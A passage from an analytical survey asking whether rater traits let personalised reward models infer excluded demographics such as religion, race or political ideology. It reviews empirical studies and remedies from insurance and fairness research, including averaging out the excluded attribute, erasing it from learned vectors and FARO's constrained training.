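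The test can also mislead, because some algorithms spread weight across inputs that carry the same information. In an example from Tschantz, two inputs predict the outcome equally well. Ridge regression, which discourages large weights, gives each input a weight of 0.5 when both are present and a weight of 1 when only one is. Whichever input the auditor starts with will therefore look like a proxy for the other. The test also requires data on T.

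### Evidence from lending and other decisions

Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, simulated a lender that uses machine learning to predict which borrowers will default. The simulation combined real mortgage applications from Boston, each with more than 40 variables, with artificial defaults. The algorithm learned from 2,000 borrowers and made predictions for another 2,000 without data on anyone's race. It still rated minority borrowers as riskier overall than white borrowers.

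Gillis also removed the ten variables most correlated with race. The gap between the median predictions for white and minority borrowers narrowed but did not close. It narrowed partly because a model with fewer variables makes less varied predictions for everyone.

Gillis also tried to predict excluded attributes from the remaining variables, and measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a method ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. Using fairly traditional loan data, Gillis reached 0.84 for whether a borrower was older than the local median and 0.90 for marital status. Lenders with richer data could probably predict these attributes more accurately.

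These results show that ordinary data can contain information about an excluded attribute, and that deleting inputs may leave a gap between groups. They don't show how much of the racial gap came from proxy use. If minority applicants had lower incomes or larger debts, a model that used those facts only to measure ability to repay would also produce a gap. Gillis acknowledges that usually nobody can separate the part of a variable that acts as a proxy from the part that carries independent information. Even a zip code contains information about the local housing market. The artificial defaults are another weakness. Gillis generated them from a model of which applications lenders had rejected, so they may reproduce the lenders' biases.

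Intuition about which variables are proxies may also be unreliable. Gillis reports that the loan data identified Black borrowers more accurately than census areas that approximate zip codes did. This comparison is doubtful, however, because the printed AUC is higher for the areas (0.86) than for the loan data (0.79).

Datta and colleagues got closer to the mechanism by looking inside the models. They trained a decision tree to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, using a standard dataset of about 48,000 people with gender removed. The tree first sorted people by relationship status, whose possible values include "husband" and "wife". The model had effectively recovered gender for many married people, although marriage might also predict income for other reasons.

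The result was weaker in a smaller dataset, which covered 125 applicants for credit in Japan and came with an expert's rules, one of which rejected unemployed, unmarried women. After Datta and colleagues removed gender, the tree split first on unemployment. On the scale from 0 to 1, the association with gender was only 0.020 for that split and 0.005 for the final decision.

Barocas and Selbst argue, from legal and theoretical analysis rather than measurement, that a model with many variables will capture how much membership in a protected group matters, whether or not membership is an input. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* examines the health records of more than 7.7 million patients and notes that there is little empirical evidence for the common belief that models encode race almost perfectly as the number of inputs grows. It is safer to assume that some information about an excluded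 attribute remains, and to measure how much.

Excluding an attribute can even widen a gap between groups. In another of Gillis's simulations, ability is equally common among white and minority borrowers, but discrimination in admissions keeps minority applicants out of college. A lender that predicts risk from college attendance alone will overestimate it for minority borrowers. A model that also includes race can treat not attending college as weaker evidence of low ability for those borrowers, which narrows the gap. A survey answer could likewise mean different things in different groups of raters. A reward model without group information has to interpret the answer the same way for everyone, and that interpretation will mostly reflect what the answer means in the larger group.

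### Whether correlation alone is a wrong

If nearly every fact about a person correlates with race or sex, correlation alone can't make it wrong to use one. Tschantz concludes that attempts to define and eliminate proxy discrimination as such must either adopt an artificially narrow definition or forbid almost all classification. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, also points out that there is no self-evident way to decide how strong a correlation must be to cause concern, or how relevant an attribute must be to excuse the correlation.

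This objection to the statistical account is weaker when the model relies on P because P reveals T. Prince and Schwarcz reply that laws against using a predictive trait exist to prevent certain outcomes, and that a proxy tends to produce the same outcomes whether or not anyone intended it. If a law stops an insurer from using genetic tests, but the insurer still charges people with a genetic risk more because its model uses the websites they visit, those people are no better off.

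Tschantz reports a different reply from the legal scholars Grimmelmann and Westreich, who hold that an employer may not do indirectly what the law forbids it to do directly. They consider the process itself objectionable. In *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, Kassam and Marino (2022) approach the question through social impact and structural racism, focusing on how an algorithm affects people who are already disadvantaged.

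Tschantz reports that Alexander and Cole hesitate to condemn an accurate proxy that nobody knows about, because they think open use of race or sex reinforces negative attitudes and a hidden proxy does not. They also recognise that this ignorance may not last. Once an organisation learns why its method works, continuing to use it is hard to distinguish from choosing the proxy deliberately. A developer who tests a reward model for proxies and finds one would be in this position.

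Ratings also differ from loans in whom a proxy disadvantages. In the survey example, the proxy makes the reward model slightly more accurate about the first group. The average prediction for that group rises from 45 per cent, the rate for all raters together, to 48.8 per cent, which is closer to the true rate of 60 per cent. But the model also predicts 52 per cent for the 30 people in the second group who said yes, although they flag the comment only 30 per cent of the time.

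How much this matters depends on why the designers excluded the attribute. If they wanted to protect privacy, correlation alone can be a problem, because a stored profile can reveal someone's religion even if the model doesn't use it. If they wanted to avoid stereotyping, the functional account is the right one, because the harm comes from the model applying the first group's habits to those 30 people.

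## Whether rater traits bring back excluded demographics

The charge that permitted attributes bring back excluded demographics depends on three premises:

1. The excluded attribute helps to predict how people rate the material in question.
2. The permitted attributes contain information about the excluded attribute.
3. The reward model predicts ratings better partly because it uses that information.

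In the omitted variable formula, the first two premises mean that β and δ both differ from zero. In a simple linear model, the third premise would then follow, but a reward model has many inputs and limited data, so it may never learn the connection. The premises also have to hold for the same attribute and the same task. If film ratings reveal a person's sex, and political affiliation predicts opinion survey answers, it does not follow that sex affects a reward model's scores.

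### How well demographics predict ratings

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had 17,280 people in the United States each rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan for toxicity. Participants also reported their demographics and experience of online abuse. The table gives each trait's effect on the odds that a person would call a random comment toxic, holding the person's other traits constant.

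| Trait | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
| Advanced degree | High school | 1.37 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 |
| Woman | Man | 0.95 (not significant) |

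An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. If someone who considers religion unimportant flags 40 per cent of comments, an otherwise similar person who considers it very important would flag about 55 per cent. By the same calculation, someone from a racial or ethnic minority would flag about 43 per cent. On this task, β is substantial for religion and sexual orientation, small for race and close to zero for sex.

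These are averages over random comments, and a trait may matter more when a comment attacks people who share it. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, used Kumar and colleagues' data to build a model for such cases. It predicts which group a text targets and then how raters from that group will judge the text. Giving the model raters' demographics and survey answers along with the text cut its average error for raters in the targeted group from 0.89 to 0.73 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The improvement for raters in general was slightly larger, from 0.88 to 0.69, perhaps because the model had fewer raters from the targeted groups to learn from.

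Even a real difference between groups may not help much to predict one person's ratings. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,614 raters on five tasks: rating the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of chatbot conversations and the sentiment of tweets. They trained Llama 3 8B with the kind of scoring layer that reward models use. One version received only the text. Others also received the rater's race, age, gender and education in words, a unique ID number for the rater, or both.

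When the texts were new but the raters had appeared in training, the demographic description improved predictions on all five tasks. The ID number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID brought no substantial further gain. The benefit of demographics almost vanished when Orlikowski and colleagues tested the models on raters who had not appeared in training. If a model had learned that older women tend to find a certain kind of joke offensive, it could have applied this to older women who were not in the training data.

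The model seems to have used demographics as a proxy for individual raters rather than learning about groups. If only one rater in the data is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her as reliably as an ID number would. Orlikowski and colleagues checked this by comparing raters with a unique combination of attributes to raters with one of the most common combinations. Demographics helped a good deal with the unique raters but brought no consistent gain for the common ones.

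This is strong evidence against assuming that demographics predict ratings, but it covers only four attributes. It leaves out political affiliation, and also religion and sexual orientation, which had the largest effects on toxicity ratings. Four of the five tasks had 104 to 506 raters, which may be too few for a model to learn a weak group pattern. A company with tens of thousands of raters might be able to train a model that learns one.

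Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that earlier studies looked at too few attributes at once, and they combine eight or so, including political ideology and sexuality. On a hate speech dataset their model achieved an F1 score of 0.725, compared with 0.608 for a model that learned each rater's habits without demographics. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.)

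Their result is open to the same objection because they split the data into training and test sets by text, not by rater. Of the 2,316 raters in the hate speech data, 2,315 appeared in training, so the model was tested almost entirely on raters it had been trained on, and a combination of eight attributes is more likely to be unique to one rater than a combination of four. The advantage over text alone also depended heavily on the text encoder. The text-only model scored 0.415 with one encoder and 0.702 with another, RoBERTa, while the best demographic model scored 0.710.

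The network in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* provides somewhat better evidence. It uses a rater's demographics to help choose which of its components will predict the rating, and it beat every rival model in every demographic group on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data. Only 40 per cent of raters in that dataset appeared in both training and testing, compared with 85 to 92 per cent in the other four. But the network also received each rater's identity, so its results can't be credited to demographics alone. A Llama model without this structure did best at predicting ratings of the safety of chatbot conversations.

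Demographics can be the best information available about a stranger but still describe that person poorly. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) compared how well different kinds of personal information that Reddit users revealed predicted their verdicts on other people's behaviour. Demographic statements were the most useful kind, but five similar past comments by the same person predicted the verdicts better.

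These results, together with the tests by Sorensen and colleagues, which also used new raters, suggest that demographics predict political opinions well and toxicity judgements modestly. There is little sign that demographics help predict how people whose ratings the model has never seen will judge politeness, intimacy or the safety of chatbot conversations.

### What survey answers reveal

*Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024) includes an early test of whether permitted attributes reveal excluded ones. The researchers used a separate model to try to predict each rater's demographics from answers to some fairly innocuous questions in Kumar and colleagues' data. These questions covered which kinds of website raters use, whether they have seen toxic comments or been a target of them, whether they think such comments are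 a problem, and whether they think technology improves people's lives.

Predictions from the answers were correct 47 per cent of the time for race and 63 per cent of the time for gender. Jaggi and colleagues conclude that the answers predict demographics substantially better than chance, especially race and gender. Whether that is right depends on how often always guessing the largest group would be correct.

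| Attribute | Guessed from survey answers | Largest group, according to Jaggi and colleagues | Largest group, according to Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 47% | 9% | 71% |
| Gender | 63% | 52% | 52% |
| Political stance | 48% | 40% | 40% |
| Importance of religion | 37% | 31% | 32% |
| Education | 57% | 52% | – |
| LGBTQ+ status | 38% | 81% | 81% |

The 9 per cent figure for race is almost certainly a mistake. If the largest racial group made up only 9 per cent of raters, there would have to be at least twelve groups. Kumar and colleagues report that 71 per cent of participants were white, and the two papers agree to within a percentage point on the other attributes that both report. Always guessing "white" would therefore have been right far more often than the model was.

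The answers can contain information about race even if accuracy is below this baseline, because a model that guesses minority groups too often can have poor accuracy and still rank people better than chance. But neither the 47 per cent for race nor the 38 per cent for LGBTQ+ status is evidence of a leak. The remaining leaks are modest, at 11 percentage points for gender, 8 for political stance, 6 for religion and 5 for education.

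The survey answers reveal gender more than any other demographic attribute, but gender had no detectable effect on toxicity ratings. Religion had the largest effect, and the answers reveal it only slightly. The answers therefore don't seem to produce a large proxy effect.

### What conversations and past ratings reveal

Conversations contain much more information than a few survey answers. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people directly stated facts such as their age, gender, religion or ethnicity, then asked Llama 3.3 70B to guess each person's demographics from the rest.

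The model guessed country with an F1 score of 0.86, compared with 0.26 for always choosing the largest group. The scores were 0.76 against 0.52 for gender, and 0.51 against 0.23 for four age brackets. When the model could reliably guess a person's country or gender, the first 5 per cent of their history was usually enough. Some of this is unsurprising, since the language a person uses with ChatGPT is a clue to where they live.

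The gender result is less impressive as a simple percentage, because the model was right about 76 per cent of the time and always guessing "man" would have been right 66 per cent of the time. The model identified 89 per cent of the men but only half of the women. When guessing age, it identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Its written explanations often relied on stereotypes, treating technical questions as a sign that the user was a man and an interest in contemporary topics as a sign of youth.

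These people were users, and some had months of conversations on record. A rater who only compares pairs of replies provides much less information. The finding applies most directly to systems that infer an attribute from the conversations of users who have never rated anything. Such a system could infer a user's country almost immediately, even if its designers had excluded nationality.

Past behaviour on recommendation services also reveals demographics. In *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026), a model given only the films recommended to each user predicted gender with 76 per cent accuracy and the correct one of seven age groups with 47 per cent accuracy. Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the largest group. On a music dataset, the accuracy for gender was 65 per cent. Beková and Alves (2026), in *Encoded but Exposed*, cite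 earlier work that inferred gender from ratings after a small number of users had disclosed theirs. They also found that a few film ratings can be enough to identify an individual user, much as a rare combination of demographics can.

Film ratings probably reveal more about the rater than ratings of AI outputs do, because people's choices of which films to watch are also informative. Raters of AI outputs often judge whatever texts they receive, so their histories contain only their judgments. The PRISM participants are closer to film viewers because they chose what to discuss with the models.

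### Whether the improvement depends on demographics

Even if a permitted attribute reveals something about an excluded one, the reward model may be using it for other reasons. Jaggi and colleagues tested many combinations of inputs on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings. The table gives the average error for four models, on the same scale from 0 to 4. "History" means other ratings by the same person, and "guessed demographics" come from the separate guessing model.

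| Input | Mistral | GPT-3.5 | Small embedding model | Large embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Text, demographics | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Text, survey | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Text, demographics, survey | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Text, history, survey | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Text, history, survey, guessed demographics | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
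| Text, history, survey, true demographics | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Jaggi and colleagues conclude that guessed demographics work about as well as true ones, but their results support the charge less strongly than this suggests. In three of the four models, once the model had the history and survey answers, true demographics reduced the error by only 0.01 and guessed demographics did not reduce it at all, so there was almost no benefit for the guesses to reproduce. In the large embedding model, true demographics reduced the error by 0.08 and guessed ones by only 0.03.

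Comparing the rating model with and without guessed demographics couldn't have shown whether it was already recovering them from rater traits. The guesses came from survey answers and rating histories that the model already had, so they contained no new information. If adding them doesn't improve its predictions, the model may already have inferred demographics from those inputs, or demographics may not help predict ratings.

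It is more informative to test whether the survey answers matter less when the model also has the true demographics. In Mistral, the survey answers reduced the error by 0.05 both without demographics (from 0.78 to 0.73) and with them (from 0.76 to 0.71). Across the four models, the reduction was 0.05 to 0.06 without demographics and 0.05 to 0.07 with them.

Fleisig and colleagues found the same pattern with a different model. The model's error was 0.88 with text alone, 0.79 with either demographics or survey answers added, and 0.69 with both. The survey answers reduced the error by 0.09 without demographics and by 0.10 with them. On this task, people's views on toxic comments seem to improve predictions mostly by adding information that demographics don't provide.

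Another possible explanation is that part of the extra improvement comes from recognising individual raters, as in Orlikowski and colleagues' experiment. Adding survey answers to demographics makes a description nearly unique. Fleisig and colleagues found that fewer than 9 per cent of the distinct sets of demographic and survey answers belonged to more than one rater. ID numbers made their model slightly worse, which counts against this explanation, but a language model may learn more easily from a distinctive description than from an arbitrary number. Testing the survey answers on new raters would show which explanation is right. Under either explanation, the improvement would not come from demographic information implicit in the survey answers.

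Fleisig and colleagues also report that race was the most useful single demographic attribute, but this finding looks fragile. A model given race and the text had an error of 0.88, the same as a model given the text alone, and most other single attributes made predictions worse. Kumar and colleagues' much larger analysis found only a small effect of race.

A partial proxy might even be useful. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that designers could use questions that correlate with demographics to recruit a representative group of raters without determining any individual's race or age, although they warn that such proxies could skew the data. Jaggi and colleagues prefer questions that improve predictions while revealing as little as possible about demographics.

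### Value profiles on two kinds of task

The value profiles that Sorensen and colleagues created provide the clearest evidence that rater traits bring back excluded demographics, and some of the clearest evidence that they don't. One language model, the encoder, writes a rater's profile, and a second, the decoder, uses it to predict how the rater will judge a new text. Sorensen and colleagues trained only the decoder. The encoder followed written instructions, which helped keep the profiles in ordinary language.

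The test used raters who had not appeared in training, so the decoder could not recognise them. The information in a profile was measured by how much it reduced the decoder's prediction loss, compared with a decoder given no information about the rater. For example, if a person's past ratings reduced the loss by 0.10 and the profile reduced it by 0.07, the profile would have kept 70 per cent of the usable information. The best profiles kept more than 70 per cent on all four large datasets.

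The profiles also influenced predictions in ways that made sense. Given two profiles and two sets of predictions, Gemini matched them correctly 80 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset. This makes it less likely that the decoder relied on a hidden code in the wording.

To find groups of similar raters, Sorensen and colleagues had the decoder predict ratings under each of 100 profiles. They then searched for the two, four or eight profiles that together best explained everyone's ratings, and assigned each rater to the profile that fitted best. This procedure used no demographics. Two groups kept 51 per cent of the usable information on a survey of American political opinions, and 60 per cent on DICES, a dataset of judgements about whether chatbot conversations are toxic or unsafe.

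As noted earlier, the two groups on the opinion survey largely corresponded to political ideology. If a reward model's designers had excluded political affiliation to protect raters' privacy, a value profile would have defeated that purpose. One profile described a rater as "Economically Conservative, but Populist on Trade", which nearly states the excluded attribute.

It is less clear that the profile is a functional proxy, meaning that it is useful because it reveals affiliation. A person's views on trade and taxes would help to predict their other opinions even if the model already knew their party, and affiliation may be predictive mainly because it summarises such views. Four profile groups predicted the answers better than raters' self-described ideology. Across the datasets, however, the best predictions generally came from using profiles and demographics together. Demographics therefore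 probably have some predictive value of their own, and a model without them could use the profile to capture part of that value.

On DICES, the profile groups cut across demographics. Raters differed mainly in how sensitive they were to offensive language in general and how much they thought context mattered. Two profile groups explained more of the disagreement than grouping raters by country, the most predictive demographic attribute. A profile can therefore capture much of the disagreement on a task without reconstructing raters' demographics.

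Kumar and colleagues' data fall in between. Eight profile groups kept at least 20 per cent of the information, much less than on the other two datasets. Four groups predicted ratings better than the importance of religion did, the most predictive demographic attribute. Disagreement about toxic comments seems to have many sources, including religion.

### Models that received the demographics

Evidence that rater traits reveal excluded demographics has to come from a model that was not given those demographics. Zhang and Çöltekin's model represents each rater as a point in space. On the hate speech data, a rater's 50 nearest neighbours had the same level of education 2.6 times as often as chance would predict. Political ideology, income and age also clustered. This clustering does not by itself prove that rater vectors encode demographics.

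The model calculates each point in the clustering from the rater's demographics, so two raters with identical demographics get identical points. The clustering may show which attributes the model relies on, but it can't show that the model recovered an attribute from other information. The network with demographic routing can't show this either, because its components specialised in different groups after it had received each rater's group as an input.

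Jaggi and colleagues briefly report a more relevant test. One of their models learned a vector for each rater, starting from random numbers, much as personalised reward models do. They could not separate these vectors by demographics. This is weak evidence against a leak, because the model predicted ratings hardly better than their baseline, so the vectors may have contained little information.

### When a model guesses the group or its views wrongly

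A language model that infers an excluded demographic from rater traits may apply its own idea of how that group thinks. The charge that traits bring back excluded demographics assumes instead that the model would recover the group's actual preferences. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) asked 23 open models to rate the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness of texts, with and without a demographic profile in the prompt. It compared the full spread of predicted ratings with that of ratings from real people who fitted the profile.

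Without a profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated raters. Adding a profile moved their ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, especially for offensiveness. This happened in models that had been through instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow requests, and Occhipinti and colleagues suggest that this training may be the cause.

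One of their examples shows how wrong a model can be. Four men and four women rated a Reddit comment about abortion laws, and both groups gave it an average of 0.375 on a scale from 0 (not offensive at all) to 1 (very offensive). Llama 70B's predictions average about 0.36 for a man and 0.05 for a woman. Eight people are too few to establish how men and women feel about the comment, but their ratings don't support such a large difference.

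These models were not trained on the raters' own judgements, and such training would probably correct some of the errors. The risk is greatest for groups with few raters, where a reward model has little data to learn from and may rely on what it learned earlier. Combined with Zaman and Garimella's results, this suggests that a leak could cause two kinds of error. A system might assume that a woman who asks about Linux is a man, or it might correctly guess that she is a woman and then misjudge what women prefer.

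### Tasks for which the charge holds

The charge is convincing for political questions, at least if the excluded attribute is ideology or party. A reward model trained on ratings of political content and given raters' stated values or rating histories will probably reconstruct their politics. The opinion survey does not show that it would also reconstruct their race or sex.

For toxicity and hate speech, a small proxy effect is plausible, most likely for religion or sexual orientation. The survey answers tested so far are poor predictors of both, and they remain just as useful when the model is also given the raters' real demographics. The effect could be larger for texts that attack a particular group, but that would need a separate test. For the safety of chatbot conversations, the claim that rater traits stand in for demographics has almost no support, because demographics explain little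 of the disagreement and raters with similar value profiles come from different demographic groups. The claim also has little support for politeness and intimacy, though that evidence covers only age, gender, race and education.

Evidence is thin on ordinary preferences between chatbot replies, the most important case for reward models. Sorensen and colleagues tested on PRISM, but they used only about 8,000 comparisons from it, and the results were too noisy to rank demographics against value profiles. The profile groups they found in PRISM differed over matters such as whether raters liked simple or comprehensive answers. Excluded demographics would add little if most disagreement about replies is of this kind, but religion could matter a great deal if it resembles the disagreement over how to comfort a grieving user. In that case, a few past ratings might be enough to reveal a rater's religion.

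## Removing a proxy, and the data this requires

If a reward model infers raters' religion from their past ratings, its designers can try to prevent this in four ways, each of which removes something different. They can drop the rating history, erase religion from the vector that represents each rater, include religion in training and average it out afterwards, or train under a fairness constraint. Only dropping the history can be done without data on raters' religion, and even then the designers need that data to check the result.

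### Dropping the trait or erasing the group

Dropping an attribute removes its proxy effect and everything else it contributed. In the earlier example of online abuse, designers would lose 20 points of real effect to remove 5 points of proxy effect. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) models a decision-maker with biased beliefs who receives a machine's predictions. In that model, excluding close proxies may also make disparities worse, because the predictions become less informative about the true differences between groups.

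Prince and Schwarcz discuss a stricter version, which allows only inputs that a regulator has approved. Under the Affordable Care Act, US health insurers may base prices only on the number of people insured, their area, their age and whether they smoke. For reward models, such a rule would exclude learned rater vectors, since nobody can approve a list of numbers without knowing what they mean.

Prince and Schwarcz also consider requiring a plausible causal link between each input and the outcome. This would sensibly exclude a rater's favourite websites. But they go too far in arguing that a causally linked variable can't be a proxy. In the example, abuse does change how people rate, but its weight still includes 5 points that are due to group membership.

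*A statistical framework for fair predictive algorithms* (Lum and Johndrow, 2016) describes another approach, which keeps the attribute but removes the information about the group from it. The simplest way is to subtract each group's average from its raters' values. In the first group 80 per cent of raters have been abused, so an abused rater there gets a value of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. In the second group the share is 30 per cent, so an abused rater gets 0.7. The groups now have the same average, and the weight on abuse falls to the correct 20 points. However, the model predicts that abused raters in the second group flag 10 points more often than abused raters in the first (20 × 0.5), but they actually flag 10 points less often. The designers also need to know every rater's group for this subtraction.

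A learned vector has no labelled entry for abuse or religion, so designers must find the group information before erasing it. The best comparison of erasure methods comes from biometrics. In *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026) studied the vectors that security systems use to recognise people by their voice, typing, gaze or walk. They trained classifiers to guess gender from the vectors, applied four erasure methods, and repeated the test.

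Removal worked well for voice. For one model, the classifiers' accuracy fell from 86.1 to 52.1 per cent, close to the chance level of 50 per cent, while the system's error rate in recognising speakers rose only from 0.90 to 0.97 per cent. Removal was much harder for typing. In one case, deleting the directions associated with gender left gender guessable 55 per cent of the time but raised the recognition error from 12 to 45 per cent, making the system almost useless. In another, a method that had worked for voice made gender slightly easier to guess. Khan and colleagues conclude that success depends more on how a vector arranges information than on how much it contains. If a rater vector stores religion and a taste for religious comfort in the same direction, erasing one will probably erase the other.

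There may not be much to erase, though. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each rater's weights into a shared part and a personal part. On Community Alignment, setting the personal part to zero changed accuracy on unseen comparisons by less than 0.1 percentage points. On PRISM, a rater's own reward direction predicted that person's choices about as well as another rater's did. The method could detect strong differences, since for artificial raters with conflicting preferences, a rater's own direction was about 40 points more accurate than someone else's. Eldagla and colleagues don't rule out weaker preferences in the real data, but if the personal part barely improves predictions, any demographic information in it can't be helping much.

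### Including the group, then averaging it out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method that removes only the proxy effect. They illustrated it with data from a US programme for unemployed workers and reported that it preserves more accuracy than banning the contentious variables. As Prince and Schwarcz explain it, the designers first train the model with the excluded attribute as an input. The model then uses the permitted attributes only for what they predict beyond the excluded one. To make predictions, the designers replace each person's value for the excluded attribute with the population average.

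Insurance researchers write the difference as a change in one probability. Let f(a, d) be the prediction for someone with permitted attribute a and excluded attribute d. As Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) show in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, a model that never receives d still uses it implicitly:

blind prediction = Σ_d P(d | a) · f(a, d)

The term P(d | a) is the guess about a person's group that the permitted attribute makes possible. Averaging replaces it with fixed shares, P*(d), that are the same for everybody:

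averaged prediction = Σ_d P*(d) · f(a, d)

In the flagging example, the blind model predicted about 52 per cent for raters who answered yes to the survey question and 37 per cent for those who answered no, only because the group that flags more often made up more of those who said yes. Averaging instead weights the groups' own flagging rates, 60 and 30 per cent, by fixed shares. With shares of one half, the prediction is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 45 per cent for both answers, which removes the spurious 15-point gap.

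The same procedure keeps the real effect of abuse. The table compares the remedies in percentage points.

| Remedy | Gap between survey answers | Gap between abused and other raters | Gap between the groups' average predictions in the abuse example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the group only | 15 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Drop the attribute too | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract group averages | 0 | 20 within each group | 0 |
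| Include the group, then average it out | 0 | 20 | 10 |

In the abuse example, averaging leaves a 10-point gap between the groups because more people in the first group have been abused. This gap is not a proxy effect, but it will dissatisfy anyone who wants equal predictions for both groups.

If the designers of a reward model average the two groups' score gaps instead of their probabilities, the result is 44.5 per cent instead of 45, because the logistic function is curved. Neither result depends on the survey answer.

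The fixed shares matter more. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) calls the actual shares in the data the most natural choice but allows others. Suppose raters choose between the comment and a milder version, and 60 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second prefer the milder one. With equal shares, the milder version gets 45 per cent and loses. If 80 per cent of the raters come from the first group and the designers use the actual shares, it gets 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54 per cent and wins. When designers choose the shares used to remove the proxy, they therefore also decide how much each group counts.

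### Training under a fairness constraint

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, build fairness into the training of the reward model itself. Their method, FARO, appeared in February 2026. For each comparison, let p be the probability that the model gives to the reply the rater actually chose:

p = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

S is a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and U is an attribute that may legitimately affect the result, such as age in an educational chatbot. Y is 1 if the model ranks the chosen reply higher and 0 if it doesn't. Designers pick one of three constraints, which must hold for every pair of groups i and j:

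- Demographic parity: |E[p | S = i] − E[p | S = j]| ≤ γ
- Equalised odds: |E[p | S = i, Y = y] − E[p | S = j, Y = y]| ≤ κ, for y = 0 and y = 1
- Counterfactual fairness: |E[p | S = i, U = k] − E[p | S = j, U = k]| ≤ μ, for every k

E is an average, and γ, κ and μ are the largest gaps the designers will tolerate. The third constraint, counterfactual fairness, is weaker here than in its usual definition, which requires that a prediction would stay the same if the same person had belonged to another group. This formula compares different people who share a value of U.

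Training then solves

min over φ, max over λ ≥ 0, of: L(φ) + λ · C(φ)

Here φ denotes the reward model's parameters, L is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and C measures how far the model violates the constraint. Training alternates between adjusting the model to reduce the total and raising the penalty λ wherever a violation remains. This is a Lagrangian method, a standard way to optimise one quantity while keeping another within limits.

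Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM and tested them on BBQ, a set of questions that can expose stereotypes. BBQ's ambiguous questions can't be answered from the text, and a model should say so. The table gives the bias score on these questions, where zero means no bias.

| Model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
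| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Bias fell in all nine cases, and accuracy on the same questions changed by between −1.3 and +4.4 points. But these changes are measured against the original language models, not against a reward model trained on PRISM without a constraint, so some of the improvement may come from training on PRISM rather than from the constraint. An experiment on US census employment data did include an unconstrained model, and the constraint reduced the parity gap from 0.037 to 0.007. Accuracy rose from 87.7 to 88.9 per cent, though that gain is smaller than the reported spread of the results.

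Choi and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how unfair the trained reward model can be. Part of that limit shrinks only with the square root of the smallest group's size. Halving that part takes four times as many people from the group, so the guarantee is weakest for small minorities.

### Equal accuracy for raters

Choi and colleagues explain that S can describe the prompt, as in a question about whether Alice or Bob is better at maths, or the user, as when a chatbot infers a student's gender. In both cases, fairness means the answer shouldn't depend on gender. But PRISM's demographics describe its participants, who both wrote the prompts and rated the replies. When S describes the rater, demographic parity means the model should predict women's choices as well as it predicts men's.

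Requiring equal accuracy can change how much influence each group has on a model that doesn't condition on raters. In the earlier example, 73 secular raters always choose reply A and 27 religious raters always choose reply B. An ordinary reward model gives A a 73 per cent chance, so p averages 0.73 for the secular raters and 0.27 for the religious ones. The only way to make these averages equal is to give both replies the same score, which gives the 27 religious raters as much influence as the 73 secular ones.

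A model that conditions on each rater's history can instead satisfy the constraint by inferring the rater's religion, which lets it predict both groups almost perfectly. Requiring equal accuracy might therefore encourage the proxy that the designers wanted to remove.

A model can also be free of proxies and still fail the usual tests of group fairness. Lindholm and colleagues construct an insurance example in which the protected trait doesn't help predict claims once the permitted data are known. The obvious price, which doesn't use the trait, still violates demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity (the requirement that people with the same prediction have the same outcomes whatever their group). Demographic parity fails because one permitted attribute is correlated with the protected trait among that company's customers. A second company with different customers could use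 the same attribute without any violation. Likewise, if a reward model's scores had to satisfy parity, designers might be allowed to use raters' experience of abuse with one pool of raters but not with another.

### Swapping the demographic in the prompt

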